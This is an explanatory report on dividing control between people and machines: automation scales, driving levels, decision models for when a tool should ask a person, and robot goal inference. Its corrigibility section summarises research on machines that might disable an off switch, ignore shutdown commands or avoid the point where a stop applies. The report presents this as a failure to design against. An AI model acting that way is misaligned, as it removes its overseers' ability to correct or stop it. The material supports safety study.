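# Shared and Autonomous Control in Robotics and Security: Where Human Intent Is Needed

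## Ways to divide control between a person and a machine

Shared control and autonomous control are two ways of splitting work between a person and a machine that acts for that person. The machine may wait for commands, share the controls with the person, or carry out a task alone. Engineers faced this choice in the 1970s with remotely operated undersea vehicles. Designers now face it with robot arms, cars, security software and AI agents (systems built on an AI model that use software tools to carry out tasks). In each field, they must decide what the machine may do by itself and where it still depends on knowing what a person wants.

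### Two cases and the basic terms

Suppose a driver on a motorway turns the wheel to change lanes. The car's radar detects another vehicle approaching fast in the next lane, and the software calculates that the two will collide if the manoeuvre continues. The driver's command is to turn, but the command alone does not reveal the driver's intent, which is the outcome he or she wants. If the car holds its lane for three seconds, a driver who wants to overtake a lorry loses little, but one who is steering around a mattress on the road may hit it.

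The other case comes from computer security. At three in the morning, a monitoring tool detects that a company's server is sending large amounts of data to an address it has never contacted before. This could be a theft or a new overnight backup. Disconnecting the server, a step security staff call containment, would stop a theft but would also take down whatever runs on the machine, perhaps the company's payment system. Nobody has given a command, but the people responsible still have an intent, which is to keep the data inside the company and the business running. Whoever configured the tool had to guess in advance how they would weigh one against the other.

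In shared control, the person and the machine act on the same controls at the same time. For example, a motor on a car's steering column might push against the driver's turn, so that the wheel's movement depends on both. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) calls this arrangement direct, because the driver and the machine both act on the steering wheel, and its output goes straight to the vehicle. The driver can also feel the machine's effort through the wheel. In the indirect arrangement, a computer reads the driver's steering, mixes it with its own and sends the result to the front wheels. The paper also uses "shared control" more loosely, for cases where the driver hands over a whole subtask, as when cruise control manages the speed and the driver steers.

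In traded control, the person and the machine take turns having full control. A driver who switches on an automated mode and later takes the wheel back has traded control twice. Definitions vary in the literature, so readers may need to check which one a writer is using. Wang and colleagues note that no single definition of shared control holds across fields, and their own review swaps the definitions of "shared" and "traded" when it traces the terms back to the 1970s.

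Shared autonomy is a narrower idea than either. The machine infers what the person is trying to do and helps them do it, while the person keeps giving input. For example, a car might infer that the driver wants to overtake and adjust its speed to reach the next gap. A car that only blocks dangerous steering does not need to infer why the driver turned.

The remaining terms describe whether the machine must wait for a person before acting. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person commands or approves the action. For example, a security tool raises an alarm but leaves a server connected until an analyst agrees to disconnect it. With a human on the loop, the tool disconnects the server by itself while an analyst watches and can stop or reverse the action. Under full autonomy, no person approves or watches each action, but the tool still acts only within the task people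 have assigned it.

Wang and colleagues point out that "the loop" can mean the loop of attention, the loop of physical control, or both. A driver who watches the road with hands off the wheel is only in the loop of attention. A daydreaming driver who still holds the wheel is only in the loop of physical control, and a sensor that just checks for hands on the wheel will not detect the inattention.

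### Ten levels of automation

The best-known attempt to classify these arrangements came from work on undersea machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how much of that work a computer could take over. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and no robot could do varied underwater jobs alone, so the practical course was to add some computing to a remotely controlled machine and keep a person for planning and judgement. In this arrangement, called supervisory control, the person sets goals and intervenes occasionally, and a computer runs the machine in between.

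With an experimental arm at the same MIT laboratory, for example, an operator could record a few positions and commands, then press one button to have the arm unscrew a nut and drop it in a box. The operator could take back control at once by pulling on the control stick. By then, the operator's control arm and the remote arm were in different positions, so the system had to remove the mismatch before work could continue.

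Sheridan and Verplank described the possible divisions of labour as a scale of ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the scale along these lines:

1. The computer offers no help; the person decides and acts.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
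5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for the server. If the analyst on duty has fallen asleep, the server stays connected at level 5, and a thief can keep copying data. At level 6 the veto period runs out and the server goes offline, so a false alarm takes down the payment system. The two levels may differ only in whether the software acts when nobody answers, so a designer who picks between them is deciding which mistake the company would rather make.

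In the upper part of the scale, from level 7 to level 9, the computer acts without asking, and the levels differ only in what the person finds out afterwards. The scale therefore measures both who decides and who gets told, but combines them in a single sequence.

According to the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted their scale to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance on which one to choose, but the book responds that the original report was never meant to give any.

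### Four functions, each with its own degree of automation

Parasuraman and colleagues did want to guide design, and they began by breaking the machine's job into parts. Their model separates four functions:

- acquiring information;
- analysing it;
- choosing an action;
- carrying the action out.

A single system can automate each of the four functions to a different degree, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) credits the 2000 model with shaping decades of experiments. It describes the model as having ten levels for each function, but the 2000 paper lists ten levels only for choosing an action.

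The model's main test for a proposed design is how the automation affects the performance of the person who works with it, because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, an analyst who used to read server logs now judges alarms, and may become worse at recognizing normal traffic. The secondary tests are the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

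Suppose the car resists the driver's turn with a motor the driver can overpower, and the security tool requests approval before it disconnects anything.

| Function | Lane change | Suspicious server |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Split: the driver checks the mirrors, and the radar measures distance and speed | High: the tool collects traffic records that no analyst could read in full |
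| Analysing it | Split: the driver judges the gap, and the software predicts a collision | High: the software rates the traffic as a probable theft, and the analyst may check |
| Choosing an action | Split: the driver chooses to turn, and the software chooses to resist without asking | Middling: the tool proposes disconnection, and the analyst decides |
| Carrying it out | Split: driver and motor both move the wheel | High: after approval the tool disconnects the server by itself |

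The table shows that the security tool is heavily automated, with one human decision in the middle, although its position at level 5 on the ten-level scale suggests a half-automated system. The quality of that decision depends heavily on the automated steps before it, because the analyst sees only what the tool has collected and flagged. The car is even harder to place on the scale. Its software acts without permission, which belongs at level 7 or above, but the driver can finish the lane change by pushing harder, which no level from 7 up provides for.

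A single number also hides differences in how systems fail. At one company, software might detect attacks and a technician disconnect machines by hand, while at another, staff look for attacks and software isolates any machine they name. Both might score near the middle of a scale. During a fast attack, the first company will probably know what is happening but act too late, while the second can act in seconds but may never notice the attack. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives a similar example from data analysis, in which software carries out an action its users have chosen (level 10 for that step) and then only suggests what the data might mean (level 4).

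Scoring each function separately does not answer Shneiderman's (2020) objection to the assumption, built into the ten levels, that more automation must leave the person with less control. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for a high degree of both. The steering motor that a driver can overpower is arguably a small example, because the software does a lot while the driver keeps final control.

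In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can fail to match what happens in real plants and control rooms. The 2025 survey of data-analysis tools similarly found that studies of level 4 systems still disagreed about whether experts showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily. The four functions are a good way to state exactly what a design does, but engineers still have to try the design to find out how well people will perform with it.

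### The levels of driving automation

Car makers and regulators mostly use a different scale, J3016, which runs from 0 to 5 and comes from the engineering standards body SAE International. Wang and colleagues report that the US road-safety regulator adopted it as the government's template. The scale focuses on the driver's role rather than the four functions.

| SAE level | Who drives | Who must be ready |
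|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | The person | The person, who drives throughout |
| 1: driver assistance | The person, while the car handles either steering or speed | The person, at every moment |
| 2: partial automation | The car handles steering and speed under the person's supervision | The person, who must watch constantly and step in without a prompt |
| 3: conditional automation | The car, within defined conditions | The person, who must take over when the car requests it |
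| 4: high automation | The car, within defined conditions | Nobody; the car must bring itself to a safe state |
| 5: full automation | The car, wherever a person could drive | Nobody |

The column on readiness is the more useful of the two. Level 2 and level 3 cars can look identical to a passenger because both steer themselves. But the level 2 driver is supposed to watch the road, while the level 3 driver may look away until alerted to take over, which makes the return of control difficult. The level also describes the feature in use, not the whole car, so one trip may include several levels.

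The car in the opening case could count as level 0. SAE's levels cover automation that drives for a sustained period and exclude systems that intervene briefly, such as emergency braking or a short push on the steering wheel. A car that opposes the driver's command at the most dangerous moment of the journey may therefore be rated lower than one with adaptive cruise control, a level 1 feature that adjusts the car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The standard was designed to classify who is driving, so a buyer can learn little from a low level about whether the car will ever act against the driver's wishes.

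Fridman (2019), in *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, goes further and argues that the six levels have too many grey areas to guide engineering. He would keep only two categories, full autonomy and shared autonomy, a term he uses broadly for any design in which the driver remains responsible for the car. He reasons that full autonomy requires exceptional performance from the sensors, maps and planning software, because no one is there to handle the rare situations that they can't. Shared autonomy needs only good performance from those components, but it must be exceptionally good at sensing the driver's state and communicating with the driver. This split loses the useful distinction between levels 2 and 3, but it makes clear that keeping a person involved creates engineering work of its own.

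*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) defines each level more formally, by the set of actions that the automation may control. This idea is easy to apply to the security tool, where the equivalent would be a list of the machines it may disconnect and the accounts it may disable.

Scales for other software have followed, including some for security tools. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses four levels, ranging from software that must wait for a user to confirm before continuing to "human-out-of-the-loop". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels named after the user's role, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) later adopted. The user is an operator who directs every action, a collaborator who plans and works alongside the agent, a consultant whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences,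 an approver who gives the go-ahead in specified risky situations, or an observer with activity logs and an emergency off switch.

A level number means little without the name of its scale. At level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the machine acts only after a person approves. At SAE level 5, the car needs no driver. At level 5 for AI agents, a person can watch the agent and switch it off. ARC describes this level as full autonomy, but in this report's terms, a person who is actually watching is a human on the loop.

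### From description to design

Dividing control takes roughly the same steps whichever scale a designer prefers. The designer first chooses which decisions need a person, such as whether a security tool may disconnect a payment server without asking. The machine then needs a way to estimate what the person wants, since a driver avoiding a mattress turns the wheel in much the same way as one overtaking a lorry. If the person and the machine both have a plan, the designer needs a rule for how much each one determines the action. If they take turns, the person must be able to resume control in time and with enough understanding to use it. Finally, the designer has to test the system with real people, because none of the scales can predict how a tired analyst or a distracted driver will behave. Most of the methods for these steps come from work on robot arms and cars. They are harder to apply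 in computer security, where the activity a tool has to interpret may come from an attacker who is trying to look like a legitimate user.

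## Choosing which decisions need a person

A designer has to find a balance between a machine that asks a person before every step, which is slow, and one that never asks, which will sometimes do things nobody wanted. Each question takes the person's time and attention, but it may let them stop an action that would have turned out badly. Asking is therefore more worthwhile when the action is doubtful, a mistake would be serious, and the person is likely to judge well.

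### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a small model. The paper is about a safety problem, why a machine that pursues a goal would ever let a person switch it off, but the model fits any request for permission.

A robot is considering one action. The action's value to a person is a number U, positive if the action helps and negative if it harms. The person knows U. The robot has only a set of probabilities for the values U might take. Its programmed aim is to get the best result for the person, and it has three options:

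- act at once, which yields U;
- do nothing (in the model, switch itself off), which yields 0;
- defer, which means announcing the action and waiting while the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

If the robot decides alone, it will act when the average value of the action, E[U], is above zero and do nothing otherwise, so the best average result it can get is max(E[U], 0). If it defers, a person who chooses well will allow the action when its actual value, U, is positive and stop it when U is negative. The result is U in the first case and 0 in the second, which averages to E[max(U, 0)].

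Deferring never has a lower expected value. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad result, deferring is strictly better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a standard theorem of decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Here the information is the person's yes or no, which reveals whether U is positive.

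The advantage of deferring disappears when the robot assigns all its probability to a single value of U, because the person's answer can't add anything. Deferring to a perfect judge then only matches what the robot would have achieved alone, and deferring to someone who might make a mistake is worse. A person who pressed the switch at random would also give the robot no useful information, so its reason to defer depends on both its own uncertainty and the person's ability to choose well.

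### What one question is worth

Suppose a server starts sending data to an unknown address at three in the morning, and the security tool estimates a 0.9 probability that disconnecting it is right. Compared with leaving the server alone, disconnecting it is worth +10 to the company if it is the right decision and −50 if it is a mistake.

Disconnecting at once yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. An analyst who always judged correctly would allow only the good disconnections, which yields 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. Consulting that analyst adds 5, so the tool should request approval if the expected loss from the delay is less than that.

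Suppose the analyst gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, whatever the case. The company then makes only 80% of the good disconnections and also makes 20% of the bad ones. The average value becomes 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 5 = 6.2, so asking is worth only 2.2 more than the 4 the company gets by acting without asking. For an error rate e, the average is 9 − 14e, which falls to 4 when e is 5/14, or about 36%. If the analyst is wrong more often than that, the company would do better to let the tool act alone, even if the analyst answered instantly.

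The break-even point moves a long way when the other numbers change:

| Case | Acting at once | Asking a perfect judge | Most that asking can gain | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | 9 | 5 | 36% |
| A mistake is easy to undo (−5) | 8.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 5% |
| A mistake costs twice as much (−100) | −1, so the tool would do nothing and get 0 | 9 | 9 | 47% |
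| The tool is 99% sure | 9.4 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 5% |

A tool with 99% confidence in a decision should refer it to an analyst only if that analyst is right more than 95% of the time. This rule is reasonable if the 99% is accurate, but an overconfident tool will bypass a competent analyst who could have corrected it.

The single error rate also combines two different mistakes, refusing good disconnections and approving bad ones. In the original case, an analyst who approves everything yields 4, the same as no analyst, but adds a delay. An analyst who refuses everything yields 0. Refusing half of the good disconnections reduces the yield by 4.5, while approving half of the bad ones reduces it by 2.5, so a nervous analyst can do more damage here than a careless one. To know whether its approval step is worth having, a company needs to measure both rates.

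Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error more mildly, assuming that a person is more likely to get close calls wrong than obvious ones. The chance that the person allows the action is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic the person is. With β at 5, the analyst would approve the +10 disconnection 88% of the time and the −50 one almost never, and asking would yield about 7.9. This model may suit a person who can see the consequences and occasionally slips, but it suits an analyst at an alarm screen less well, because a disastrous disconnection and a useful one may look identical there.

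For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², they derive the advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty multiplied by E[π′], which measures how sharply the person's chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better. The second is the loss from being overruled for no good reason. Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrides what the robot would otherwise have done, and |μ| is how much the robot expects to lose each time if the override has nothing to do with U. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler would use an off switch almost at random, so the car should not offer one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended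 the result to any pattern of belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

### Doubts about wants, doubts about facts, and the cost of waiting

The probability of 0.1 in the server example could reflect uncertainty about a fact, such as whether the traffic is a theft or a backup. It could also reflect uncertainty about what the company wants. Even when the traffic is known to be a theft, the company might rather lose the data than stop taking payments.

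Only people can settle what they want, but they can often do so in advance. The company's managers can decide during working hours how much downtime they would accept to stop a theft, and the tool can apply their answer at three in the morning. Whether tonight's traffic is a backup has to be settled tonight, but the analyst may know no more about it than the tool does. The tool might get a quicker and more reliable answer from the backup schedule than from a phone call. In the off-switch game, the robot has no such alternative, because the person's decision is its only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs and then decide for itself.

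*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where the person and the machine each know something the other does not. In one example, a person wants to delete some files, and her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. She knows which. Her assistant has code that works on only one version, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. The right code is worth +3 on the old version and +5 on the new one. Old code on the new version fails harmlessly (−1), but new code on the old version crashes the computer (−5).

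If the assistant always asks but can't say which code it has, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Skipping the question when a mistake would do little harm therefore helps, even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

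If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would approve only a match, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this: when one side knows everything the other knows, or can be told it, that side can safely make the whole decision. A security alert is therefore more valuable when it gives an analyst the destination, volume and recent history of the traffic than when it says only "Disconnect server? Yes/No". But the same paper shows that giving the person only somewhat more information, or allowing only limited communication, can reduce how much the machine defers under the best joint policy.

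These models assume no penalty for waiting, and Garber and colleagues note that the main results of the original game depend on this assumption. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) subtracts a penalty for deferring, so a machine with no doubts does worse by deferring, even to a perfectly rational person. In the server example, if each minute of waiting lowers the payoff by 0.25, the machine should wait up to 20 minutes for a perfect analyst but less than nine for one who errs 20% of the time. If the analyst on call usually takes half an hour to reach a laptop, the approval step reduces the expected payoff however good the analyst is.

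A reversible action can solve part of this problem. The tool could block the server's outgoing connection for ten minutes, leave payments running if the network allows it, and use that time to ask a person whether to extend the block. The block would stop most of the harm that waiting for an answer would otherwise cause.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI agents built on language models, which often receive incomplete instructions. Their agent weighs the expected gain from a question against the user's effort in answering it. They criticize the common alternative, a fixed confidence threshold below which the agent asks, because developers have to tune it separately for each task. As the table above shows, a question at 90% confidence is worth ten times as much when the loss from a mistake is 50 as when it is 5, but an agent with a threshold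 of 85% would act without asking in both cases.

Users also have limited attention. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the allocation of limited human oversight as a separate problem from learning what the person wants. An analyst who has answered forty trivial questions will probably answer the next one less carefully, so unnecessary questions make the answers to important ones less useful.

### When the machine's model is wrong

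The machine calculates the value of asking a person from its own estimates, so if those estimates are wrong, it may stop asking when it most needs correction.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines this with a robot that infers what a person values from their orders, then takes the action that scores best on its estimate. If its model is sound and the person sometimes gives bad orders, this robot does better than one that obeys every order, but it has to disobey sometimes to do so.

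They then gave the robot a faulty list of the features that people care about. In simulations, a robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than it should have been, but still did better than one that always obeyed. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, suppose a security tool scores outcomes only by data lost and hours of downtime. An analyst orders it to keep a cleaned server offline until investigators have copied the disk. The order adds downtime and saves no data, so the tool will treat this sensible order as a mistake however it weights the two features.

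Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot obeys the first several orders (ten in their simulation) and checks how often it would have done the same by following its own model after seeing only one order. If the agreement is poor, the model is probably missing something, so the robot stays obedient. This check improved the robot's performance when its model lacked features and did no long-run harm when the model was complete. They conclude that designers should for now "err on the side of obedience".

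Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that such checks catch only the errors their designers thought of. Suppose the machine's software gives a good action and a bad one the same label. If the person always chooses the good action, the machine can predict every choice correctly and pass the trial, then perform the bad action indefinitely.

In his main example, the only fault is a sign error. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which. In one machine in ten, the error turns the −50 into +54. The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because 2 and 54 are both greater than 1. In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and the risky action is really worth −50, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5, more than the best possible outcome of 2. A shutdown command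 does not help, because the machine treats it as evidence about which value is correct and would continue whether it was 2 or 54.

Carey proposes instead that the machine's code make it stop on command, whatever its own calculation favors. The person can then recommend the safe action and shut down any machine that ignores the advice, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty machine will avoid the point at which the command applies if it can, and the losses then return. He therefore wants a shutdown module small and simple enough for engineers to verify, and a design that gives the machine no incentive to remove or evade it. He thinks this is feasible but does not supply such a design.

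*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a related dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, and the Berkeley centre led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper. The institute points out that a machine that has learned all it can from watching people has no remaining reason to defer to them. This does no harm if what it learned is correct, but if its model was wrong from the start, further observation may only make it more confident. The objection is therefore most serious in the cases Carey describes. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that a machine might not value learning, or might doubt that a person's response would reveal their actual preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the game assumes the machine is already trying to do what the person wants, which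 nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that programming a robot to be less certain than its evidence warrants makes it more likely to wait but reduces the value it produces, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead builds deference into the machine's goals, so that deference does not depend on uncertainty. Part of the construction checks whether an "off" reply from the person would still shut the machine down. The guarantee is mathematical and holds for machines that actually have those goals.

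For a company setting up a security tool today, the critics' case supports using the calculation only to decide which routine questions are worth an analyst's time. Fixed rules that the tool's confidence cannot override should determine whether it obeys a command to stop and whether it may take the few actions that would be ruinous if its model were wrong.

### Responsibility without approval of every act

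A system could do well on all these calculations and still leave nobody answerable for what it does. This worry has been most prominent in the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and many governments want people to keep "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) aims to define the phrase precisely enough for engineers to use.

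They begin by arguing that having a person in the loop is not enough for control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process but has neither the information nor the options to control it. They derive two necessary conditions for control from philosophical work on when people are responsible for their actions.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that different reasons or facts would have led to different behaviour. An image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies illustrates a failure of this condition. It was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it gave good answers only until someone showed it a husky in the snow.

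The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

Neither condition requires a person's approval. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems, for example, steer planes apart in a split second, and pilots defer to them by default but can override them. Pilots' responsibilities include checking beforehand that the system will let them do what is right, a duty shared by the engineers and inspectors they rely on. Other writers on weapons, however, insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control is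 possible in principle without such a decision, but doubt that commanders currently have the training and understanding it would require.

Suppose the tool disconnects the server at three in the morning without anyone's approval. If it reacts to any large transfer to a new address, it would have cut off a backup as readily as a theft, so it fails the tracking condition in the same way as the snow detector. The company can improve the tool by giving it the backup schedule and a rule about when the payment system must stay online. It can also change the tool's surroundings by moving the payment system to another machine, so that a mistaken disconnection does less harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists.

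Tracing depends on who chose the settings. A security manager satisfies the condition, even while asleep, if she has seen that one disconnection in ten is a mistake and knows that she will have to explain the next mistake. If the vendor's engineers know the error rate but the manager does not, nobody satisfies it. Waking an analyst to approve the disconnection would not help, because the analyst knows even less about how often the tool is wrong.

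The claim holds in this example, because an unapproved disconnection that meets both conditions is under better human control than an approved one that meets neither. But the conditions don't specify how much responsiveness is enough, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people may disagree about which reasons count. The manager's rules also cover only the situations she foresaw. An attacker who learned them could send harmless traffic that looks like a theft and make the tool take down the payment system. The company might still want someone awake to approve disconnecting a server that important.

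## Working out a person's goal from their actions

The rules for when to ask a person start from a probability, such as the 0.9 that the security tool gave to disconnecting the server. A machine that helps someone steer a robot arm needs a similar probability, but it can't stop every half second to ask which cup the person wants. It has to estimate the goal from the person's movements, a task called goal inference. The usual method starts with a list of possible goals and a model of how someone heading for each goal would move. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each goal from the person's actual movements.

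### From a path to a probability

The simplest predictor picks whichever object is nearest to the robot's hand. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, call this "amnesic" prediction because it ignores where the hand came from, which is often the best clue to where the person wants it to go. Bayes' rule lets the machine use the path as well:

P(goal | path) = P(path | goal) × P(goal) ÷ (the sum of that product over every goal on the list)

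P(goal), the prior, is how likely the goal was before the person moved. P(path | goal) is how likely someone with that goal is to take this path.

The maximum-entropy model is a common way to fill in P(path | goal). It gives every path a cost and assumes that people mostly take cheap paths, with some error:

P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−cost)

Each extra unit of cost multiplies a path's probability by 1/e, or about 0.37. This distribution has the most entropy of any with the same average cost, so it assumes the least about how people stray from the best path.

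While the person is still moving, the machine has seen only the first part of the path. Dragan and Srinivasa fill in the rest with the cheapest route to each goal, then compare the total with the cheapest route from the start:

detour = cost so far + cheapest cost from here to the goal − cheapest cost from the start to the goal

The probability of the movement so far is then roughly exp(−detour). Without the subtraction, the method would be biased towards nearby goals, because every path to a distant goal is long.

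Suppose the cost function is the length of the path, and a user has moved the arm 2 units. Goal A was 3 units from the start and is still 3 units away. Goal B was 8 units from the start and is now 6 units away.

| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight from the start | 3 | 8 |
| Through the current point | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| Detour | 2 | 0 |
| exp(−detour) | 0.135 | 1 |
| Probability, with equal priors | 0.12 | 0.88 |

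The user has moved straight towards B, which would have wasted 2 units of movement if they wanted A, so B's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. The nearest-goal rule picks A instead.

That figure depends on the prior and on the scale of the cost. If this user picks up A nine times out of ten, B's probability drops to 0.45. With equal priors, B's probability would rise to 0.998 at a cost of 3 per unit of length and fall to 0.73 at a cost of 0.5. A high cost per unit suits someone with precise control. A lower cost is safer for a person with a tremor, who will wander off the straight line whatever the goal.

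Engineers can learn the cost function from recordings of people doing the task, by finding the one that makes the recorded paths most probable. This technique, inverse reinforcement learning, is practical when the machine can move in only a few directions. An arm with many joints needs far more examples, so designers often guess the function instead. For their cost function, Dragan and Srinivasa used the sum of the hand's squared speed along the path.

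The researchers compared the path-based method with the nearest-goal rule on recordings of eight students who used their own arm movements to make a robot grasp one of two objects on a table. The path-based method identified the right object for significantly more of each movement. The target was always the farther object, which put the nearest-goal rule at a disadvantage, but the researchers estimate that the path-based method would still have done better with a fair mix of targets.

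A model based on users taking short paths can misjudge their goal. If one object stands directly behind another, a straight path to the near one is also the start of a straight path to the far one, and even a slight wobble then makes the far one look more likely. Some users also moved the robot one joint at a time, which such a model will treat as a detour.

People also change goals partway through a movement. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020) simulated 500 movements among three to five goals, with a user who switched goals along the way and whose signal sometimes dropped out. The path-based method identified the current goal 59% of the time, against 87% for both Gopinath and Argall's own method and a version of Bayes' rule that allows for a change of goal at each step. Gopinath and Argall's method gradually discounts old evidence, so the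 goals return to equal probabilities if the user stops moving.

### When the machine's own help counts as evidence

When paths are compared by a simple measure such as length, the comparison between goals depends only on where the arm started and where it is now. This shortcut works if the user caused all of the motion, but it fails once the machine starts to help, as Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) point out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*.

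Suppose the software in the example initially rates A as slightly more likely than B and moves the arm 2 units straight towards A, while the user does nothing. The detour is now 0 for A and about 1.6 for B. Even before the software includes its initial estimate, the formula gives A a probability of about 0.83, although the user has provided no evidence. If the software gives more help as a goal's probability rises, it will push harder towards A and raise A's probability further.

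Their remedy is to count only the user's inputs. At each moment, the software takes the arm's actual position and works out where the user's command alone would have sent it. It scores that command by how well it serves each goal, then multiplies the scores together:

P(inputs | goal) = the product, over time, of P(input | position, goal)

The machine's own motion changes the position from which it interprets the person's inputs, but the motion isn't evidence of the person's goal. When the robot in the demonstration moved without any input, the probabilities of the possible goals stayed the same.

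Javdani and colleagues then had ten people with robotics experience use two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. The study compared two ways of acting on the probabilities. Both used the same predictor, so the results don't show how much the remedy improves prediction.

The remedy also assumes that people steer as though they had no help, and some participants clearly didn't. One mostly let the robot move on its own and gave only small corrections. This person never gave input in one direction because the robot was already moving that way. Inputs like these show how the user wanted to change the robot's motion, not the path the user would have taken alone. Dragan and Srinivasa similarly found that prediction was harder when the robot took over more readily, because people moved less precisely.

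People push back when a robot heads for the wrong object, which lowers the software's confidence in its guess, but only if they notice the mistake. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the user feel what the robot has inferred. While the software is unsure, the arm moves most easily towards the inferred goal and resists more in other directions. Once the software's confidence passes a threshold, the arm also pulls towards the goal. User studies in three settings found better task performance and closer agreement between user and robot than with ordinary shared autonomy. However, the pull might bring the original problem back, since a user who gives way to it will produce inputs that seem to confirm the guess.

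### When the goal is missing from the list

Bayes' rule divides a total probability of 1 among the goals on the list, so one of them can look almost certain even when the person wants something that isn't on the list. Suppose the user in the example is reaching for a third object that the software doesn't know about, and the path so far is a detour of 5 if the goal is A and 9 if it is B. Both goals explain the path very badly, but B is much worse, so A's probability comes out at 0.98.

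Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) saw the same thing in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* when they moved a simulated arm directly to an unlisted goal. The probability of one listed goal quickly rose to 1, and assistance based on that probability would have taken all control away from the user.

Their method therefore scores how well each goal explains the movement before comparing it with the others. The score is

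β = t × k ÷ (2 × (λ + detour))

where t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions in each action, and λ is a constant that keeps β finite when the path is perfect. A longer movement gives the user more chances to be clumsy, so the formula tolerates a larger detour as time passes. If β is low for every goal, the software concludes that the list is incomplete and leaves the person in control. The person then demonstrates the new task a few times, and the software learns a cost function from the demonstrations and adds it to the list. A cost function can describe more than a location, so the new entry can be a skill such as pouring.

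Eleven users did each task with no assistance, with standard assistance and with the new method. They used a keyboard and a simulated arm because the pandemic ruled out a real robot.

- When the goal was on the list, the new method did about as well as standard assistance. Users made fewer errors and pressed fewer keys than they did unaided.
- When the goal was missing, standard assistance pushed users towards the wrong place. The new method did better on both errors and effort, roughly matching unaided control.
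- After five demonstrations of the missing task, the new method reduced the effort of reaching an unlisted location, though it didn't make users more accurate. It helped more with pouring, where the movements also became more efficient.

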